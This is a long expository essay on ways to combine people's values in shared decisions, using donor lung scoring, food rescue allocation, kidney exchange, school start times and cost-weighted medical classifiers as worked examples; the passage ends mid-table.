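A platform can rank posts differently for every user, but patients waiting for a donor lung must share one rule because each lung can go to only one of them. These patients disagree about what the rule should prioritize. To combine people's values, the decision-maker can average their utilities, add up weighted criteria into a score, or model each person's views and use the models to cast votes on their behalf. Where people do not have to share a rule, the decision-maker can give each person a separate threshold.

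| Method | When it is possible | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the utilities | People have put numbers on the same outcomes | One person's unit of utility is worth a known amount of another's |
| Weight the criteria in a score | People accept a common list of measurable criteria | A shortfall on one criterion can be made up on another, at the same rate for everyone |
| Let models of each person vote | Each person has made enough choices to predict how they would rank new options | Rankings say enough about what people want, and someone has settled how many votes each person gets |
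| Give each person a threshold | The action affects mainly that person and does not use up a scarce supply | People know their own values and report them honestly |

### Adding up utilities

Suppose a clinic wants one threshold for giving two patients, Ann and Ben, a follow-up test. Ann thinks a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she gives a miss a weight of 9 and a false alarm a weight of 1, and her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Ben thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he gives each a weight of 1, and his threshold is 50%. Adding their weights gives 2 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, so the joint threshold is 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%.

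But Ben's costs could just as well be 10 and 10. His own threshold would still be 50%, and he would give the same answers in any interview, but the joint threshold would rise to 11/(11 + 19), or 37%. Ann's and Ben's choices can't show which version is right, because they reveal only how each person trades one outcome against another. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

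Averaging the two thresholds gives 30%, but this assumes that the harms of the two errors add up to the same total for everybody. Quality-adjusted life years use a similar convention, setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for every respondent. This is a reasonable way to treat people as equals, but nobody has measured whether a healthy year matters equally to them.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains why adding is still hard to avoid. Suppose each person's choices between gambles fit expected utility, the group's choices do too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's costs by ten amounts to giving him ten times the weight, and Harsanyi's conditions allow either version.

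Some people reject the conditions themselves. The economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum gives the same score to handing a prize to one of two equally deserving people and tossing a coin for it, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. A decision-maker who agrees with Diamond cares about how chances are shared as well as who ends up with what, but a sum of utilities for the final outcomes leaves out how chances are shared.

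Ann and Ben may not need a joint threshold. If the test affects only the patient and the clinic has plenty of capacity, the clinic can test Ann at a 10% risk and Ben at 50%. A shared threshold between those figures, such as 30%, would deny Ann a test she wants if her risk were 20%, and give Ben one he doesn't want if his were 40%. Separate thresholds stop working when tests are scarce, because testing Ann at such a low risk takes up appointments that other patients need, and anyone who wants to be seen sooner has a reason to exaggerate their fear of a missed diagnosis.

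### Letting models vote

Rankings have no units, so using them avoids the question of how much Ben's units are worth. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings have a different limitation. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person dictates the result.

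When a rule combines people's rankings, removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose five voters are choosing which of three recipients gets a charity's only load of food. Three voters rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. Two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it, so the pantry wins with 7 points to the shelter's 6 and the school's 2. If the school closes for the day, the shelter beats the pantry by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about either.

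Voting is still useful under Arrow's theorem, but every voting rule will sometimes produce a result of this kind, so the designers have to decide which kind they can tolerate. The theorem does not apply to Harsanyi's sum, which uses information about how strongly people feel, but the sum requires comparing one person's feelings with another's.

When a shop offered surplus food to 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, staff picked a recipient organisation and a volunteer drove the food there. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations on an allocation system that would represent all four groups.

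Each participant chose one recipient from each of several pairs, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty, access to food, size and how recently they had received a donation. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices, much as analysts do in a discrete choice experiment. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then picked the model they thought represented them better.

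When a donation comes in, every model ranks the eligible recipients and the allocator combines the rankings by Borda count. The groups have unequal influence. Participants said how much each should have, and on average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A dispatcher sees the resulting list and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the allocator by replaying past donations. Compared with the staff's past decisions, it sent food to poorer areas with worse access to food, spread donations more evenly, and kept drives about the same length. Participants thought the process was fairer, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. A replay cannot show whether a volunteer would have accepted each trip or whether anyone would have eaten better. The group of participants was also small, and recipient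 organisations could represent their hungry clients only indirectly.

### Weighting criteria: the American lung score

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, began ranking lung patients by a score out of 100. Its old policy sorted patients into 36 classes, largely by distance and blood type, and considered urgency only within each class. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a far less urgent one at 249. Under the new policy, each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each criterion. Each rating is multiplied by the criterion's weight, and the results are added to give the score.

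To gather views on the weights, the network ran an online exercise in 2020 using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included patients' relatives. Participants compared the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), taking eight minutes on average. Software then found the weights that best fitted their answers. Someone who rated urgency twice as important as biology and four times as important as efficiency would have weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%.

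When the groups weighed only urgency against survival after the transplant, members of the general public gave survival 64% of the weight, while hospital professionals gave it 44%. Staff of the organisations that recover donated organs ranked priority for past living donors first, but every other group ranked it last or second to last.

The network also commissioned an analysis of the old policy, to find the weights that would best reproduce its rankings.

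| Criterion | Old policy, inferred | 2020 exercise, groups counted equally | Weights from 2023 | Weights from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Biology that makes matching hard (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 (for the old policy, age) | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.89% |
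| Having donated an organ while alive | – | 11% | 5% | 4.72% |
| Efficiency (distance from the donor) | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 81% comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that the figure would be far lower over more realistic distances. A weight is meaningful only in relation to the range it covers. The exercise has the same problem, because a person cannot sensibly say how much more urgency matters than distance without knowing how many days of life and how many miles are involved.

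The exercise was advisory. The network's lung transplantation committee proposed the final weights, and the network's board adopted them. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the committee's reasons. The committee raised the weights for urgency and survival after transplant to 25% each because that balance saved the most lives, before and after transplant combined, of the options it had simulated. Putting twice as much weight on urgency would have cut simulated deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 231, but slightly more recipients would have died within two years. Past living donors got less than half the weight respondents wanted, because they very rarely need lungs and extra points for them would have been taken from other criteria. The committee also switched from one-year to five-year survival in judging a transplant's success, after an analysis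 indicated that five-year outcomes could be predicted with similar confidence. This change also addressed participants' complaints that one year was too short.

### Two patients, one changed weight

Two hypothetical adults are alike in blood type, height, antibodies and expected survival after a transplant. Without a transplant, the first would live an average of 200 days of the coming year and the second 330. The first patient's hospital is 500 nautical miles from the donor, and the second's is 50.

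The policy calculates the urgency rating from d, the expected number of days:

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

The curve is steep for the sickest patients because a lost day matters more to them. Someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their chances with each day. The formula gives the first patient 0.137 and the second 0.015. Their ratings are 0.75 and 0.98 on the current distance scale, which is set out in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The table leaves out the points on which they are equal.

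| | More urgent, 500 miles away | Less urgent, 50 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency points at a weight of 25 | 3.42 | 0.38 |
| Efficiency points at a weight of 10 | 7.50 | 9.80 |
| **Total** | **10.92** | **10.18** |
| Urgency points at a weight of 23.61 | 3.23 | 0.36 |
| Efficiency points at a weight of 15 | 11.25 | 14.70 |
| **Total** | **14.48** | **15.06** |

Raising the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15, and shrinking the others in proportion so that the total stays at 100, moves the lungs from the sicker patient to the nearer one. The order flips when efficiency reaches about 12.8. Neither patient's condition has changed, and a better forecast of survival would not settle which of them should come first. (The actual 2023 policy used a gentler distance scale, under which the sicker patient would have led by about 1.5 points.)

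### The blood type correction

Three months after the new score took effect, the network found that transplants to people with blood type O had fallen from 308 to 276, while transplants to people with every other blood type had risen. People with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any blood type can accept those lungs, so type O patients compete with everyone else for the only organs they can use.

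*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) traces the mistake to the simulation behind the policy. The simulation had allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, and had predicted that their transplant rate would rise.

The committee had given blood type a weight of 5%, but type O patients received only 0.455 of the possible 5 points. The policy's curve for antibodies shows how that can happen. It gives a patient who cannot accept a share q of donors a rating of (100^q − 1)/99, so a patient who cannot accept half of all donors gets 9/99 of the 5 points, which is also 0.455. Only a patient incompatible with nearly every donor would have earned close to 5. Anyone who read only the published weights would have greatly overestimated how much the policy helped type O patients.

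In September 2023 the network kept the weight but changed the scale, giving type O patients the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Lyden and colleagues estimate that the transplant rate for type O then rose by 29%, after adjusting for differences between patients, though it was still the lowest of any type. They also estimate that if the corrected scale had been in place from the start, about 58 more type O patients would have had transplants in the first six and a half months, and 4.6 fewer would have died waiting. About 4 more type A patients would have died, and total deaths would have stayed at roughly 105.

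### Results, and the change of 2026

American surgeons performed a record 3,404 lung transplants in 2024, the first full year under the corrected score. According to Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the death rate among the sickest patients on the list was 37% lower than in 2015. The rate for all adults fell to 13.4 deaths per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024, perhaps because the sickest had left the list quickly in the first year. The number of donors also grew over the period, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the score.

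Large gaps between groups of patients remained. Patients with type AB blood received transplants at more than three times the rate of those with type O, although death rates for the blood types had mostly converged. Patients between 150 and 160 cm tall had the highest death rate of any height group, probably because the height scale helps people below 150 cm much more. Lungs also travelled further, with over half going 500 miles or more, compared with less than 15% under the old policy.

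Longer lists of distant hospitals take time to work through, and the organisations that recover organs increasingly skipped down the list to place lungs quickly, allocating about 15% of lungs out of order in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, wanted this to stop, and the network's board asked the lung committee for changes that would make the list easier to follow.

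The committee was reluctant because skipping was already becoming less common and its simulations suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and for the shortest patients. At its November meeting, twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked a 15% weight on efficiency with a steeper penalty for distance, and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to its own minutes (also OPTN, 2025). The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after a year unless the board renews or replaces them.

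The board had a real problem to solve, because carefully chosen weights don't help patients whom staff skip. But it changed the weights before consulting the public, and it overrode the first choice of the committee it had asked for advice. A 2026 modelling study, reported in the trade magazine RT, found that the heavier weight on proximity could displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates.

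### Public judgements as a tie-breaker

Kidney exchange offers a more cautious way to use public opinion. Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but is not a match, and an exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or pair 3, but not both. Either swap produces two transplants, so maximising the number of transplants doesn't determine which to choose.

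Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to make that choice and no other. They first asked people which characteristics should and should not affect who gets a kidney. From the answers they built eight patient profiles that combined two ages, two levels of past drinking and two states of general health. A further 289 people then compared the profiles in pairs. The researchers gave each profile a score s, fitted so that the chance of people choosing profile i over profile j was close to

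s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The algorithm finds the largest number of transplants possible and, among the sets of that size, picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations, younger, healthier patients who drank little got kidneys more often than they would have without the scores, and patients with the least favoured profiles got them less often. The results depended mostly on how the scores ranked the profiles, and little on the exact values. This is reassuring because people usually report which profile they prefer more reliably than how strongly they prefer it.

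Using the scores only to break ties limits the harm that prejudice can do. If two favoured patients score 1 each and three unpopular ones score 0.1 each, an algorithm that maximised the total score would choose the two favoured patients, by 2 to 0.3, and one fewer person would get a kidney. An algorithm that used the scores only as a tie-breaker would always choose three transplants over two.

But it does not protect everyone. A patient whose only chances come in tied sets could keep losing because of the public's view of drinkers. Putting the number of transplants first is itself a value judgement. It rules out, for instance, giving up one transplant so that the others last much longer.

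### Protecting people from the majority's weights

The kidney study shows how easily popular weights can penalise an unpopular group. A group can also lose out because hardly anyone has thought about it. A patient network for Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, commenting on the 2026 lung weights in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, explained that this rare disease causes severe bleeding as well as lung damage. Patients need repeated transfusions, which leave many with antibodies against most donors. They depend on finding a rare match, often far away, so a heavier penalty for distance especially hurts them. An exercise with 196 participants would be unlikely to include many of them, and the director of a tissue-typing laboratory commented that he could find no modelling of such patients.

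One reply is to exclude criteria that nobody should use. Freedman and colleagues asked people which criteria to exclude before asking for any comparisons, and the lung score does not include race. Exclusion stops people from voting directly for a prejudice, but it does not guarantee equal results. Black patients had the lowest lung transplant rate of any racial group in 2024, at 250 per 100 patient-years compared with 366 for White patients. These raw rates do not show the cause of the difference, which could be diagnosis, biology, hospital practice or the score itself.

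Floors are stronger because outsiders can check them. The lung committee wanted children to keep at least the access they had under the old policy. In simulations, children's transplant rate was sometimes lower than under the old policy when the weight on being under 18 was below 10%, and raising the weight above 20% barely improved the rate, so the committee chose 20%. The kidney algorithm also has a floor on the number of transplants.

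*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) proposes a floor for each region, meaning a minimum level of benefit. Sharing organs across regions wastes fewer of them, so in principle every region can gain. But in Okada's model, a rule that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions would do better on their own. Okada's method searches for the best policy that leaves no region noticeably worse off than it would be alone. Every floor leaves someone else worse off, and here that may be a sicker patient in a region with few donors. A regional floor is therefore easier to defend as a way to keep regions in the system than as fairness between patients.

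Expert review has a mixed record in the lung case. Specialists caught the fall in type O transplants within months, but a mistake in expert modelling had caused it. The patients harmed were in the blood group that makes up half the waiting list, so large groups can lose out as well as small ones. Review also works better for individuals than any set of weights can. A hospital that thinks the score misjudges a patient can ask for more points on any criterion except efficiency, and nine members of a twelve-person board consider the case. This does not help the patients with rare antibodies who wrote in about the 2026 change, because they lose points for distance, which counts as efficiency.

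## Letting people choose between worked-out plans: school start times

An organ network has to set its weights in advance because a computer must rank the patients every time a donor appears. A school district changes its timetable once in many years, so its leaders can look at finished timetables and pick one. This helps when they cannot state their weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that timetable A needs 450 buses and changes the start times of 100 schools, while timetable B needs 480 buses and changes 50. Let w be the number of extra buses that would be as bad as changing one school's start time. The total burden, measured in buses, is then 450 + 100w for A and 480 + 50w for B, so A is better only if w is below 0.6. Hardly anyone knows whether their own w is that low, but a school board could look at both timetables, see which schools' start times change, and say which timetable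 it prefers.

### From bus routes to start times

A bus that drops pupils at a school at 7:30 can collect a second load for a school that starts at 8:30 and a third for one that starts at 9:30. If every school started at 8:30, the district would need far more buses. Keeping bus costs down therefore means starting some schools early and others late. Teenagers lose sleep when school starts early, and young children get home in the dark when it starts late. Either start time can clash with parents' working hours.

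Boston's schools spent more than a tenth of their budget on transport. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that costs rose every year although fewer pupils rode the buses. The start times mostly dated from 1990, when the district sorted schools into three tiers and promised to rotate them every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, and elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

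A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition the district held that year. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain the team's method in *From School Buses to Start Times*. The software first assigns pupils to stops and joins the stops into bus trips, one school at a time. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and longer rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. Then it picks one set for every school at once, so that as many buses as possible can go on to another school. The cheapest routes for one school may occupy its buses for too long to let them serve another. In tests on artificial districts, preparing two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20%.

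The bus routes Boston's staff drew by hand required 650 buses, and the software's routes required 530. The district cautiously took only 50 buses off the road in the first year. That saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Recomputing all the routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the team used an approximation to choose start times. If a bus can finish one trip and begin another after a gap of g minutes, and T is the longest gap worth bridging, the pair of trips gets a cost of

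−(1 − g/T)

for gaps shorter than T, and 0 otherwise. With T at 30 minutes, a bus that can start its next trip at once scores −1, and one that loses ten minutes scores −0.67. Adding these scores for all the trips of two schools shows how well a given pair of start times fits together. The team also added a term that spreads schools across the morning, because the pairwise scores alone put too few schools at the early and late ends.

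Other goals are also expressed as penalties, either on one school's start time or on the combination of two schools' times. The software can penalise early high school starts, late elementary finishes or any departure from the current timetable. It can also promote fairness by penalising the squared difference between two groups' average scores. The district gives each goal a weight, and the software searches for the timetable with the lowest weighted total. It starts from a random timetable and finds the best time for one school at a time, keeping the others fixed, until changing any single school's time would not lower the total.

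Different weights produce different timetables, so running the software with many sets of weights traces out a trade-off curve. Boston could therefore use the weights to generate plans to consider, without first having to defend any particular set.

### Why Boston stopped optimising for preferences

The first curve plotted the number of buses against the preferences of families and staff. In a survey that began in autumn 2016, parents and staff scored every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, in 15-minute steps, on a scale from 1 to 7. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, then averaged them, giving parents double weight. The rescaling stopped people who gave high marks to everything from distorting the result, but it also gave a parent who might lose her job over a 7:15 start the same weight as one who would only complain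 about it.

People tended to favour times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Satisfying them was expensive because buses cannot serve several schools that all start in the same half hour. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, each extra point of satisfaction could cost dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. (The second figure looks too high. Boston's savings work out at about $100,000 per bus, so a few dozen buses would cost a few million a year.)

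The district concluded that the average score meant little because every start time had supporters and critics at every school. It turned to broader goals from its public consultation: fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted these benefits shared fairly. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs among such goals and found that the first two required few or no extra buses. The goals were easier to agree on partly because they left out what any particular family would have to give up.

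### Two weeks in December 2017

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future start times should follow these goals. The district also published a time for each school, to take effect the following autumn.

| | Existing timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
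| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |
| Students in other major racial groups starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | lower than for White students | about 54% |

The plan would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. On these measures, teenagers would have gained most, and White students' advantage in start times would have disappeared.

But the plan changed the start time of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools were to move from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and others expected to pay for more after-school care. Some high school students would have finished too late for jobs or sports. More than 8,000 people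 signed a petition, and about 80 people testified against the timetable. Two weeks after the vote, the district shelved it but kept the new bus routes.

### A bad objective, a bad process or the wrong losers?

A Boston Globe opinion piece argued that the algorithm, which many people blamed, had done what officials asked. The parents' group Quest Parents circulated the article as *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017). The record supports this argument. In the first part of her essay, Goodman reports that school administrators told the committee their chosen goals had won out over "minimizing overall change in the system". The software could have penalised change, and the team's technical appendix lists that option. Leaving out the penalty is equivalent to setting w to zero in the example above, where A then beats B however many schools A moves.

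A penalty for changing start times would have preserved more of the existing inequality, because the existing timetable favoured richer and Whiter schools. The district never settled whether fairness meant an equal share of good start times or an equal share of disruption, and the two were in conflict.

Goodman puts more of the blame on the process. The consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but it asked what people valued in the abstract. Families could not try out the model, and they did not see how it would change their mornings until the timetable came out. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people who understood the goals would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall. That may be true, but a parent can agree and still be unable to get a child to school at 7:15. Goodman acknowledges that too many families might have found the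 change unacceptable however well anyone explained it.

The plan may also have failed because the families who stood to lose from it were well organised. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city, and most of the protesters in photographs appear to be White. Schools with more disadvantaged students had also returned fewer surveys. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, and a lawyers' group opposed the plan too, because poorer households have less freedom to rearrange their days. Organised families may explain why the protest was so loud, but not why groups that spoke for the people the plan was meant to help joined it.

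These explanations are compatible, but the missing objective is the best documented. It let the losses grow large, and the process did not reveal them until a few months before they would have affected families.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. A California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by July 2022. Delarue and Martin took on the project with Zhen Lian and describe it in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025), a paper in Management Science.

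Lian calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma because officials know the goals and limits but cannot solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but do not know the goals. The two groups usually work through this in a long series of meetings. If officials need to see 30 plans before they know what they want, and each plan takes a week to request and discuss, the process takes 30 weeks. Cutting the computing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds per plan would save only about 15 hours in total, whereas letting officials run the software themselves would remove most of the waiting. The researchers' mathematical model of the two teams supports this, and they conclude that districts gain more from better interactive tools than from faster algorithms.

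Speed still matters, because few people will keep experimenting with a tool that takes half an hour to produce a result. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team used a simpler approximation of bus costs and looked for timetables that were good enough instead of the best. This cut the time needed to produce one timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. The researchers narrowed the options to a few thousand good timetables and built a spreadsheet in which officials ticked boxes to set conditions and saw the best timetables that met them.

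Researchers call this way of working interactive optimisation. Officials began with goals that were neither well defined nor ranked. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), they could see from each plan how a condition would affect bus costs, community preferences and existing routines, then keep that condition, drop it or add another. The timetable they chose matched the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together, which was not among Boston's main goals. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes the same kind of process for drawing school zones, where people revise their goals and limits after seeing the maps those limits produce.

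Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested how much conversation helps. They cut the San Francisco problem down to ten schools and three start times, which still leaves 59,049 possible timetables. One language model played a principal, parent or official with a hidden utility function, and another tried to find the timetable the character would like best. The second model succeeded 65% of the time in a conversation but only 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the character tried to explain everything at the start. This is good evidence that people leave things out when they describe what they want. But the characters' utilities never changed, so the test could not show what happens when a real official changes her mind after seeing a plan.

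### What San Francisco adopted

The district chose its timetable by April 2021 and announced it in May. Three start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30) would replace 19, according to the district's press release (SFUSD, 2021). Of the 127 schools listed in the release, 48 kept their start time and 15 moved by an hour or more. The new times took effect that August, and the district kept them the following year. The researchers put the savings at more than $5 million a year. The district put them at about $3 million, a figure its spokesperson repeated a year later in Piedmont Exedra's *Later start times present new challenges for school leaders*.

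In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at elementary schools and at schools that combine elementary and middle grades. The researchers report that a majority approved of the changes. They put the survey's size at about 27,000 parents and staff, but Patel (2023) counts 6,304 responses in *Surprise?*, a student analysis of the results. The larger number may be how many people were invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5.

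| Start time the parent's school received | Average satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these averages cover everyone who gave a rating, between 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. People's opinion of the timetable depended heavily on whether they had benefited from it, so the survey is weak evidence that they approved of how officials chose it. Black respondents' ratings averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents' 3.41. The survey also left out high school families, whose children were supposed to benefit most.

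### The two cities compared

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Why start times had to change | The district wanted to improve them | State law required it |
| What families were used to | A timetable largely unchanged since 1990 | More than a year of pandemic schedules |
| How officials explored plans | Scenarios that researchers ran for them | A spreadsheet they could use themselves |
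| Time to compute a plan | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 62% |
| Notice to families | About nine months | Under three months |
| What happened | Withdrawn within weeks | Adopted and kept |

San Francisco gave families much less notice than Boston, so short notice alone cannot explain Boston's failure. The smaller number of changes probably helped, although most schools still moved. The law must have helped too, because parents could not demand that high schools keep their early starts, and so must the pandemic, because the old routines had already broken down. With only two cities and many differences between them, nobody can say how much of San Francisco's success was due to the spreadsheet.

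It is also unclear how much say people outside the district's offices had in the choice. Drossman and colleagues list principals and parents among the people who used the tools, whereas UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers. If policymakers did most of the choosing, San Francisco was not really a test of Goodman's proposal to let the public try out the model before anyone settled on a plan.

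### Options, losers and the right to choose

Nobody can compare a few thousand timetables, so someone has to cut them down to a handful, and that person has a good deal of power. If all the remaining plans move 80% of schools, a board that would prefer to move 30% will never find out that it could. The plans should therefore differ in ways that matter to people, and not only in their totals. Planners have worked on this for decades. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* cites, among other forerunners, a 1982 method for generating alternative land-use plans.

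The people choosing also need to see who loses. A trade-off curve shows totals and averages, and a plan that looks excellent on it may move one school from 9:30 to 7:15. A list of changes by school would show that, but not the effect on a parent with children at three schools, none of which moves very far. The MIT team's method could account for such families because it can attach a penalty to any pair of schools, but the district would first have to count the families with children at both.

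Finally, someone must have the authority to choose, and the people who lose out must accept that authority or at least be able to appeal. Goodman suggests a tool that would show a family how its request would affect everyone else's timetable. Boston's committee had the legal authority to act, but its unanimous vote approved a set of goals, whereas the families who protested were objecting to buses at dawn. In San Francisco, the state had already decided that teenagers would start school later, so the district only had to choose how.

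## Applying the values in training or at the moment of decision

The builders of software that reads chest X-rays cannot inspect each decision beforehand, so they have to specify in numbers how bad each kind of error is. They can use weighted training, in which the model learns from a loss that penalises some errors more than others. Or they can use decision-stage adjustment, in which the model learns to give calibrated probabilities and the builders apply those numbers afterwards. In theory both methods lead to the same decisions, but in practice they can produce quite different models.

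### Proper scoring rules

Training changes a model's settings step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions were from what happened. A badly chosen loss can produce outputs that are not probabilities at all. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia. Count pneumonia as 1 and its absence as 0, and let the loss be the plain distance between the prediction p and the result. The average loss is then

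0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is lowest when p is 0. A model trained this way would report no risk for a group in which nearly a third are ill.

A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss without this fault. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard definition: whatever the true probability q, the average loss is lowest at p = q and nowhere else. The most common example is log loss, which is −ln p when the condition is present and −ln(1 − p) when it is absent. Its average is

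−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only at p = q. For the patients in the example, the best output is therefore 0.3. The squared difference between prediction and result, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper too. A model trained with either loss may still be miscalibrated because it learns from limited data, so its builders have to check its calibration.

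### A miss that is 99 times as bad

Weighted training has three steps:

1. Give every past case a weight equal to the cost of getting it wrong, which is c_FN if the condition was present and c_FP if it was absent.
2. Train the model to minimise the weighted total of the log losses.
3. Act when the output is at least 0.5.

Decision-stage adjustment also has three:

1. Train the model with a strictly proper scoring rule, counting every case equally.
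2. Check the calibration on cases the model has not seen, and correct it if necessary.
3. Act when the probability is at or above the decision threshold, c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. In weighted training, each patient with pneumonia counts 99 times, as if the builders had put 99 copies of the X-ray into the training data. If the true risk is q and the model's output is s, the average weighted loss is

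−99q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

This is lowest when 99q/s = (1 − q)/(1 − s), which gives

s = 99q/(99q + 1 − q)

| True risk | Output after weighted training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.999 |

The output reaches 0.5 exactly where the true risk reaches 1%, so both procedures select the same patients. But the weighted outputs are no longer calibrated, and they cluster near 1. Someone who knows the weights can convert them back to risks, but small errors in the outputs then become large errors in the risks. For example, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and one of 0.995 to a risk of 67%.

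The crowding also means that learning to distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% risk reduces the weighted loss only slightly. Suppose half the patients are at 10% and half at 50%. Under ordinary log loss, a model that cannot distinguish them does best by giving everyone 30%. Learning to distinguish them reduces that loss by 0.102, from 0.611 to 0.509. If we scale the weighted loss so that giving everyone 30% also produces a loss of 0.611, a model that already inflates its outputs reduces its loss by only 0.0065 when it learns the same distinction, about a sixteenth as much.

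Gans describes another practical problem. Training normally includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme outputs. This penalty does not grow in proportion to the cost weights, so an output of 0.5 may no longer correspond to a true risk of 1%.

### The chest X-ray experiments

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model serves people's goals better if it learns from a loss that contains those goals, as many engineers assume. They used two standard tasks, diagnosing conditions from chest X-rays and classifying small photographs, and in each they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained the same kind of model with and without the weights, then converted the unweighted model's outputs with a general version of the formula above. They judged both models by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise,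 so the comparison should have favoured the model trained with the weights.

Decision-stage adjustment did better on average in every test. The table shows its advantage over weighted training, averaged over five training runs of each.

| Class with the extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in the value of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
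| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
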